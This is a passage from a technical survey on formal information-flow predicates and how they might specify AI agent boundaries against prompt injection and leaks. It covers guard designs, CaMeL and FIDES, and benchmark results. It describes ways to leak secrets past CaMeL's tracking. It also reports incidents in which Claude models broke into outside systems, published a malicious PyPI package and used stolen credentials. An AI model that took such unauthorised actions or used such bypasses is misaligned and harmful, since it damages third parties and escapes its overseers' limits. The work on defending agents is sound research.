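In practice, readers see that this month's notice is missing, since they can't wait forever to check that the notices have stopped. Finite traces can capture this practical version of the leak if they include a monthly tick, because two ticks with no notice between them are possible only after an order. Infinite traces are still useful if a promise has no deadline.

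#### Predicates for infinite traces

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general theory covering such requirements. It shows that every hyperproperty is the intersection of a safety hyperproperty and a liveness hyperproperty, and gives a verification technique for the safety part. This technique doesn't apply to the basic security predicates, because adding traces can repair any violation of a predicate, while a violation of a safety hyperproperty can't be repaired.

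Milushev and Clarke (2012), in *Towards Incrementalization of Holistic Hyperproperties*, instead convert conditions on whole traces into conditions on single steps. One of their examples requires that, for every sequence of bits a system can produce, it can also produce the sequence with every bit flipped. The step-by-step version relates the states of two copies of the system. Whenever one copy can produce a bit, the other must be able to produce the opposite bit, and the resulting states must again be related. A relation with this property proves the condition even for endless runs. This technique, called *coinduction*, needs no base case.

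This is close to unwinding and has the same weakness, since a secure system may fail the step-by-step condition.

In *Coinductive unwinding of security-relevant hyperproperties*, Milushev and Clarke extended unwinding to infinite systems in this way. Milushev's thesis develops the approach into a framework with the same structure as MAKS, in which unwinding relations imply predicates and predicates combine into known security properties. For finite traces, the properties keep their original meaning, but most of the predicates do not. Their meaning changes because an endless trace may have no last secret event, so deletion has to apply to any secret event.

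The new deletion predicate is stricter than BSD. Suppose a secret login must come before a secret payment, and the observer sees neither. BSD holds because it deletes the payment before the login. The new predicate also requires deleting the login from ⟨login, payment⟩ while keeping the payment. The resulting trace, ⟨payment⟩, is impossible, so the predicate fails even though the observer learns nothing.

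The basic security predicates combine "for every run" with "there is a run". Correnson and Finkbeiner note in *Coinductive Proofs for Temporal Hyperliveness* (2025) that few proof systems support hyperproperties of this form. They develop coinductive proofs for a class of these hyperproperties in which the relation between the runs must be a safety condition.

### From specification to program

A MAKS proof is about a set of traces, so it is of little use if the program that an attacker interacts with can do things that its specification does not describe.

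Mantel and Sabelfeld connected the two levels for a small language in which several *threads*, or sequences of instructions, run at once and share memory. Timing matters here even if the attacker has no clock. Suppose thread 1 runs a long loop only if a secret bit is 1, and in either case then sets a public variable to 1. Thread 2 waits for a moderate time and then sets the variable to 0. Thread 1 finishes last if the secret bit is 1, and thread 2 finishes last if it is 0, so the variable ends up equal to the secret bit even though neither thread contains an instruction to copy it.

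The language has a timing-sensitive definition called *strong security*, which rules out such leaks regardless of how the system schedules the threads. Mantel and Sabelfeld translated programs into state-event systems and chose a security property built from the MAKS predicates BSD and BSI. They proved that a program is strongly secure if and only if its translation has this property. MAKS can therefore express at least one timing-sensitive definition of security.

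They then added instructions for sending messages between programs that have separate memories. In this extended language, the whole distributed system is secure if each thread is secure, so a programmer can check the threads individually. One way to do this is with a *security type system*, which labels variables as secret or public and rejects instructions that could leak a secret. The system can also include other components, written in any language, if they have proofs in MAKS.

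Each new programming language needs its own translation and proof, although the first step of Mantel and Sabelfeld's two-step translation does not depend on the language. The result also covers only what the language's semantics describes. For example, if the semantics does not include a processor's power consumption, neither the program-level proof nor the MAKS proof rules out a leak to an attacker who can measure it.

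CoSMeDis goes in the opposite direction, from the specification to the program. Isabelle generates the core of each node as Scala code from the same definitions that the proofs use. This removes the need to prove that a separately written core matches its specification, though one still has to trust the code generator. The developers wrote the web interface around the core by hand, and a mistake there could still reveal a private post.

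## Whether AI component boundaries could be specified this way

An AI agent is a program that lets a large language model act through *tools*, such as functions that read mail, search the web or make payments. A boundary specification for an agent or one of its components would state what may pass in and out. The basic security predicates seem suited to this because they constrain what crosses an interface without specifying how the component works inside. None of the work on AI agents discussed here uses MAKS, and the earlier MAKS studies of software agents, such as the one on comparison shopping, dealt with programs with specified behaviour rather than trained models. Whether the predicates would work for AI components remains open, and depends largely on whether the framework's assumptions hold for them.

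Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, writes about boundaries more generally, using the word to mean an approximate causal separation between two regions, such as a cell membrane or the firewall around a local network. The *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* lists four of his posts, one of which defines boundaries as *directed Markov blankets*. A Markov blanket is a set of variables through which all influence between an inside and an outside must pass, and the directed version separates inward from outward influence. In MAKS, each direction would need its own view.

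### One view for each direction

Suppose an assistant reads its user's mail, answers questions from strangers and makes payments. The outward view, which protects the user's secrets, puts the messages that strangers receive in V, the arrival of private data in C, and internal steps in N. BSD then requires that whatever a stranger receives could also have been sent if the private data had not arrived.

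The inward view protects against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent is only supposed to read, and the model follows them. C contains the arrival of untrusted text, and V contains the user's instructions and the agent's consequential actions. Events in C must not affect events in V. The words "visible" and "confidential" no longer fit, since nobody is trying to learn a secret.

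Under this view, the two kinds of predicate rule out different attacks:

- **Deletion (BSD):** untrusted text can't cause an action. If the agent pays a stranger only after an email tells it to, deleting the email leaves a payment that is impossible without it.
- **Insertion (BSI):** untrusted text can't prevent an action. If an email can talk the agent out of paying the rent, inserting that email before the payment gives an impossible trace.

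The user's instructions have to be in V. If they were don't-care events, a correction could add the instruction "pay the stranger", and BSD would hold even for a hijacked agent.

### Whether the events are known

A MAKS specification starts from a fixed set of events, which suits agents that use tools fairly well. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) models an agent as a loop that at each step queries the language model, calls a tool, or finishes with a response. Each tool call with its arguments can be an event, and a run is then a trace.

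It is harder to decide which differences between outputs matter. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether a scheduling agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 reveals why its user is busy. Their first analysis found a statistically significant signal, but when they read the raw outputs, they saw that the agent had offered the same slots in both conditions. The signal came from a word count that had picked up an incidental difference in phrasing. If an event is defined as the exact text of a message, harmless rewording counts as a leak, but if it is defined as only the list of slots, an agent could hide a signal in the wording without violating any predicate.

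### When every trace is possible

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the surrounding software usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. The standard formula never makes a probability exactly zero, so the model can write any text after any prompt unless the software excludes some tokens.

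This makes the predicates useless for the model itself. Suppose secret text may reach the model at any time, and the model may write a token at any time. Every sequence of these events is then a possible trace, so all 14 predicates hold, as they did for the machine that repeated its secret input 99% of the time. A model that repeated a password from its prompt would still satisfy them, because it could also have written the same characters by chance.

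Always picking the most probable token causes the opposite problem. The prompt then determines the output completely, so BSD fails if private text changes a single word of a public reply. Many systems exclude improbable tokens and sample from the rest. Whether BSD holds could then depend on whether one token falls just above or just below the cutoff.

Pandey and colleagues use a condition that ignores probability in a different way. For a run t, let low(t) be the public inputs, hi(t) the private context, D(hi(t)) the part of that context that the agent may reveal, and α(obs(t)) the relevant content of what it discloses. Any two runs t and t′ must satisfy:

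if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

In their example, a scheduling assistant may reveal whether its user is free but not why the user is busy. An assistant that offers slot 10 if another slot holds an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 if that slot holds a confidential interview, violates the condition. So does an assistant that tosses a coin to choose between the two free slots, although the coin reveals nothing. BSD accepts the coin toss, but would also accept a coin whose bias depended on the interview.

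For agents that sample at random, Pandey and colleagues instead recommend a probabilistic condition. The disclosure must be statistically independent of the remaining private context once the public inputs and the authorised information are fixed. They also prove that no finite number of test runs is enough to determine with certainty, for every possible agent, whether it meets this condition.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) defines a small programming language for agents and proves a form of probabilistic noninterference for every program in it, including programs that run code written by a language model. Roughly, if two inputs look the same to an observer, then the probabilities of what the observer sees afterwards must be *compatible*. Two sets of probabilities are compatible if adding up the larger probability for each outcome gives at most 1. Either set may total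 less than 1 because a program may never finish.

For example, suppose that with one secret, a program answers *yes* with probability 0.6 and otherwise gives no answer. With another secret, it answers *yes* with probability 0.5, *no* with probability 0.4, and otherwise gives no answer. The larger probability for each answer is 0.6 for *yes* and 0.4 for *no*. These add up to 1, so the two sets of probabilities are compatible. If *no* had probability 0.5 with the second secret, the total would be 1.1, and the program would be insecure. For programs that always finish, the condition requires each answer to have the same probability with both secrets. Garby and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, a proof assistant.

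### Specifying the program around the model

An engineer can also keep the possibilistic predicates by specifying only the program around the model. This program receives the model's requests and permits or blocks each tool call. It is ordinary software, and the model's requests are inputs it can't control.

The guard must be a separate component. If the guard and a randomly sampling model were one component, the wrong design would satisfy more predicates. Without a guard, every trace would be possible and all 14 predicates would hold. But a guard that blocked payments after untrusted text arrived would make some traces impossible, and BSI would fail.

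Now consider the guard alone. It receives *clean* requests from a model that has received only trusted text, and *tainted* requests from a model that has received untrusted text. Under the inward view, C contains the tainted requests, V contains the clean requests and the payments, and N is empty. Suppose the guard accepts requests at any time. Three possible designs differ as follows:

| When the guard pays | BSD | BSI |
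|---|---|---|
| After any request | Fails on ⟨tainted, pay⟩ | Holds |
| After a clean request, unless it has ever received a tainted one | Holds | Fails because ⟨tainted, clean, pay⟩ is impossible |
| After a clean request, whatever else it has received | Holds | Holds |

The attacker can trigger payments in the first design and block them in the second, but can do neither in the third.

In the third design, the preservation theorems extend BSD from the guard to the whole agent. BSD holds automatically for both models, because the one that receives untrusted text takes part in no visible event and the one that makes clean requests takes part in no confidential event. The guard can absorb any tainted request that a correction adds. This works for any two models, whatever text they produce.

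### CaMeL

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an agent of roughly the third design, called CaMeL, in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A *privileged* model receives the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted version of the programming language Python. It never receives untrusted text.
2. An interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
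3. When the plan needs something from an untrusted text, a *quarantined* model extracts it. This model has no access to tools, and its answer goes into a variable that the privileged model does not see.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks these labels and allows or denies the call.

Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in a chat channel and send him a message. An attacker who posts in the channel can't add a tool call to the plan, but can supply a false address. The policy can stop this attack by requiring the recipient's address to come from a trusted source.

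CaMeL has no security theorem comparable to the one for LLMbda, and Garby and colleagues describe two ways to leak a secret through it. One exploits code that does not run. In a version of their example, a plan starts with two variables, *rich* and *tmp*, both true. If the user's bank balance is above a threshold, the plan sets *tmp* to false. If *tmp* is still true, it sets *rich* to false. It then sends an email if *rich* is true, so the email reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL misses this leak because it changes a variable's label only when an assignment to that variable runs. With a high balance, the assignment to *rich* never runs, so *rich* still counts as public. BSD would not hold here, because the email is impossible without the high balance.

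The other leak lies outside the tracked part of the system. Whether a policy blocks a plan can depend on a secret, and an ordinary Python loop retries blocked plans without tracking that dependence. An attacker who can exploit the retries can extract the whole secret, one bit at a time. A proof about the interpreter would not cover this leak if the set of events in the proof did not include the retries.

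### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built a more flexible agent called FIDES. It also replaces untrusted text with variables, but the planning model can read a variable's contents when necessary. Doing so taints the conversation, and a policy then blocks consequential tool calls. When a yes-or-no answer is enough, the planner can get one from a quarantined model instead, and a policy may allow this despite the risk because one bit is too small to carry an attacker's instructions.

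For example, a user might ask the agent to create a calendar entry if an email requests a meeting. The entry has to depend on the email, so BSD fails under the inward view even if the agent works perfectly. This is an intended release, but in the inward direction, and the basic predicates cannot permit it.

Costa and colleagues prove a guarantee called *explicit secrecy*. For each path that the agent can follow, a function g describes the path's effect on stored data. If two sets of stored data, d₁ and d₂, have the same public part, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) must too. The condition does not cover what an observer learns from the choice of path. An agent that messages Alice if a secret is *yes* and Bob if it is *no* can satisfy explicit secrecy but would violate BSD. The proof also assumes that the model is deterministic.

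Costa and colleagues considered full noninterference, which covers the choice of path, but rejected it as too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any tool call with public effects after a call that may read a secret. A guard that satisfied BSD under the outward view would be about as restrictive, because it can't determine whether a model's next request depends on a secret the model has received.

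### How well they work

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated environments: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. Attackers plant instructions in the data the agent reads. *SecureClaw* (2026) and *Kairos* (2026) reran CaMeL to compare it with other defences, and Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) ran it without attacks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested FIDES with newer models than the original study used.

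| System | Tested by | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) |
| CaMeL | *Kairos*, two models | 0.2% and 0.4% | 38% and 40% |
| CaMeL | Nikolaou and colleagues | Not tested | 49 of 97 (51%) |
| FIDES | Costa and colleagues, GPT-4o | 0 | 41% to 59%, depending on the environment |
| FIDES | Kolluri and colleagues, o3-mini | 0 | 50% without human approval |

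The tests used different models and adaptations, so small differences between rows mean little, but the protection is strong. The benchmark counted 152 successful attacks against the unprotected basic agent that Costa and colleagues used for comparison, and three against FIDES with its policies on. Costa and colleagues inspected those three and found no real violation. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports a similar case with a different defence. An attacker recommended hotel B in the reviews of hotel A, and the agent correctly booked hotel A but quoted the reviews to its user. The benchmark counted this as a successful attack because hotel B's name appeared in the output, although the policy allowed that flow.

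Blocking consequential actions after any untrusted text leaves more tasks unfinished. Costa and colleagues' basic agent completed 99% of the banking tasks with no policy, but only 38% with this one. That policy is the second design in the table of guards, and BSI fails for it. FIDES completed 53% under the same kind of policy, because hiding text in variables keeps untrusted text out of the conversation for longer.

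Kolluri and colleagues recovered some of the loss by telling the planning model about the policies and letting it ask the user to approve a piece of data instead of each action that depends on it. If an email lists ten things to do, for example, the user can approve the email once. With o3-mini, their agent completed 59% of tasks without human approval, compared with 50% for FIDES and 24% for an agent that needs approval for every consequential action.

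### What checking one run can't catch

Neither CaMeL nor FIDES would catch the assistant that offers slot 11 because of an interview. Pandey and colleagues surveyed six defences, including these two, and found that none compares different runs. They prove that a monitor that sees one run at a time, and never raises a false alarm, can't detect any violation of their condition. Each run on its own could belong to a secure system, so any alarm could be false. McLean's argument that no set of traces can express confidentiality has the same structure.

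They also tested this with nine language models as judges. When the models checked the scheduling assistant's actions one by one, eight blocked nothing in 30 trials each, and the ninth blocked something in three trials. Given both runs together, eight models detected the leak in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick detected it in 17.

A MAKS proof is completed before anyone uses the system and covers every possible run, so this limit on monitors does not apply to it. The easiest design to prove secure would give the component that chooses a slot only the list of free times. That component would then take part in no confidential events, so its predicates would hold automatically. Pandey and colleagues recommend the same design as a form of prevention, although it gives up any benefit the private information would have brought.

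### Shared memory

The composition theorems require that no event be a don't-care event for both components that share it. Agents that work together often break this rule by using a common memory, such as a file of notes. If a note is neither secret nor visible to an outsider, it is natural to treat it as a don't-care event in every agent's view. Each agent's proof may then rely on changing notes that other agents have already acted on. More than two agents may also share a note, but MAKS allows at most two components to share an event.

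The memory could be a separate component, with different events for each agent's reads and writes. This works well if some agents only write and others only read. An agent's corrections can then add or remove notes, as long as the memory accepts every note and the readers can handle whatever they find. If the same agent both reads and writes, corrections may pass in both directions, and the theorem requires FCIA, the most demanding condition for connecting components. Making the reads confidential for the memory doesn't help, because the memory would then have to be able to return any value at any time, including values that nobody had stored.

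Even a single agent has shared memory, because each of a model's replies can depend on everything earlier in the conversation. LLMbda therefore labels the conversation. In one of Garby and colleagues' examples, a program tells the model to remember that x is false, then, if a secret bit is 1, tells it to set x to true, and finally asks for x. The interpreter stops the program before the second message, because otherwise the secret bit would determine whether a public conversation contains that message. A program can avoid the problem by making a temporary copy of the conversation and discarding the copy afterwards.

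With several agents, a guard also needs access to what passes between them. *SafeFlow* (2026) traces information from its source to an unsafe action through the agents' messages, plans and tool calls. Three other guards in its comparison use only the prompt and the pending action. SafeFlow gets some of the information it uses to reconstruct these paths from a language model. The model's answers can vary from run to run, but a MAKS proof would need labels that stay the same.

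### Leaks that need two agents

Information can also leak when each agent reveals only things that seem harmless. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) tests this by splitting a sensitive fact among several agents so that no single agent can reveal it. An adversary who questions them all can often reconstruct the fact, even if each agent follows standard privacy practices. In one defence, each agent reasons about what the adversary may be trying to learn, which reduces leaks but makes the agents noticeably less useful. In another, the agents consult each other before answering, which balances privacy and usefulness better.

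*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey, describes this kind of leak as the one that controls on individual steps address least.

MAKS would detect some of these failures before anyone connects the agents. Suppose one agent tells callers that Ana visits a certain clinic on Tuesdays, and another tells them that the clinic treats only addiction. If Ana's visits are confidential for the whole system but not for the first agent, the views are incompatible and the composition theorem does not apply. But the framework has no good way to express the requirement that callers must not learn both facts. Either fact may be public if the other stays secret, but a view has to classify each event separately.

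The same problem arises when a single agent reveals too much over several steps. Pandey and colleagues gave an agent running on Qwen3-30B a calendar task with a limit on how much it could disclose in total. Each disclosure was permissible on its own, but the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that checked whether each action fitted the task, it still did so in 20 of 60. A guard that kept a running total prevented every violation. The limit is an ordinary safety property, so a monitor that follows a single run is enough to enforce it. An agent running on Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

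### When the wiring is wrong

A composition theorem applies to the connections in the formal model, which may differ from those in the real system. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. By September, Anthropic had found a fourth case and searched about 481 million transcripts for more. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software is installed from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

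A boundary specification for the test environment would have contained no event for uploading a package to PyPI. A proof based on it could have been correct without covering what happened. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. The specification would therefore have been useful only if someone had also checked that the real connections matched it, for example by trying to reach the internet from inside the environment before each test.

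Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these cases from one that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. In that case, the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorised actions online. A correct list of connections would not have prevented this, because the connection was intentional. The specification would also have had to state which actions were allowed over that connection.

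### Replacing the model

Companies retrain and replace their models often. As the 16-trace example showed, removing a few traces can break a predicate. A new model may remove some traces and add others, so a predicate proved for the old model would need a new proof.

Evidence about a model's good behaviour has the same weakness. When Anthropic recreated part of one incident in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Pandey and colleagues found no leak in 80 test runs of their scheduling task with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They point out that the safety of such a system comes from the model rather than the guard, and may not carry over to the next model.

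A proof about the guard avoids this problem because it treats the model's requests as arbitrary inputs. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) takes this approach to commitments that an AI agent can't break. One of its conditions requires that the agent's own computation and requests leave the protected parts of the system unchanged. Another requires that if the rest of the system can make a change in one configuration, it can make the same change without any step by the agent in any other configuration that agrees on the protected parts. Neither condition depends on how the agent chooses its requests.

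These conditions closely resemble unwinding conditions, with the agent's steps as the confidential events. The condition on the agent's own steps corresponds to lrf, which relates the states before and after a confidential event. The condition on the rest of the system corresponds to osc, which requires related states to match each other's steps. Among the recent work on AI agents, this is closest in form to a MAKS proof, although it does not use the MAKS framework.

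The guarantees of CaMeL and FIDES hold only partly when the model changes. Both systems trust the user, the tools and the planning model, as Kolluri and colleagues explain, and they do not protect against a planner that misunderstands its task. In the Claude incidents, the model that chose the actions caused the problem without anyone having to inject malicious text, and a guard that trusts clean requests would not have classified the model's requests as tainted. An engineer who does not trust the planner must put all of its requests in C, and the guard can then act only on direct instructions from the user.

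### What carries over

The predicates do not suit a language model on its own, but several ideas from MAKS could help to specify the software around it. One is to state separately what must not cause an event and what must not prevent it, for both outgoing and incoming information. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), for example, an agent may browse the web at first and later gain access to internal systems, as long as it permanently loses the ability to communicate externally at that point. This is system B from the section on the predicates, with web requests as the visible event and access to internal data as the secret one. BSD holds because no web request reveals that the agent has seen internal data. BSI fails because each web request reveals that the agent has not seen any yet. Most companies would accept that, and a specification with separate predicates can require BSD without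 requiring BSI.

A specification could also state what each component must accept from the others. In the third guard design, the guard must never refuse a tainted request. Real services often refuse requests, for example when their queue is full or a sender exceeds a rate limit. If tainted and clean requests share a queue, an attacker could fill it and stop legitimate payments. Requiring a component to be total in certain events would expose this problem during design.

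Finally, Mantel's advice that few components should handle both secret and visible events carries over. Meta's rule does something similar for whole agents. Until someone finds a reliable defence against prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of the following properties in one session, unless a human or another reliable check supervises it:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
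- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

The two views show what each permitted pair still leaves open:

| Properties | Can secrets reach outsiders? | Can untrusted text affect actions? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | No, because there are no outputs | No, because there are no actions |
| A and C | No, because there are no secrets | Yes, but the actions can't touch anything sensitive |
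| B and C | Yes, so this needs a proof | No, because there is no untrusted text |

An agent with properties B and C is safe from prompt injection but can still send a secret to the wrong person by mistake. Meta notes that the rule does not cover such mistakes, and that supervision can fail too if users approve warnings without reading them.
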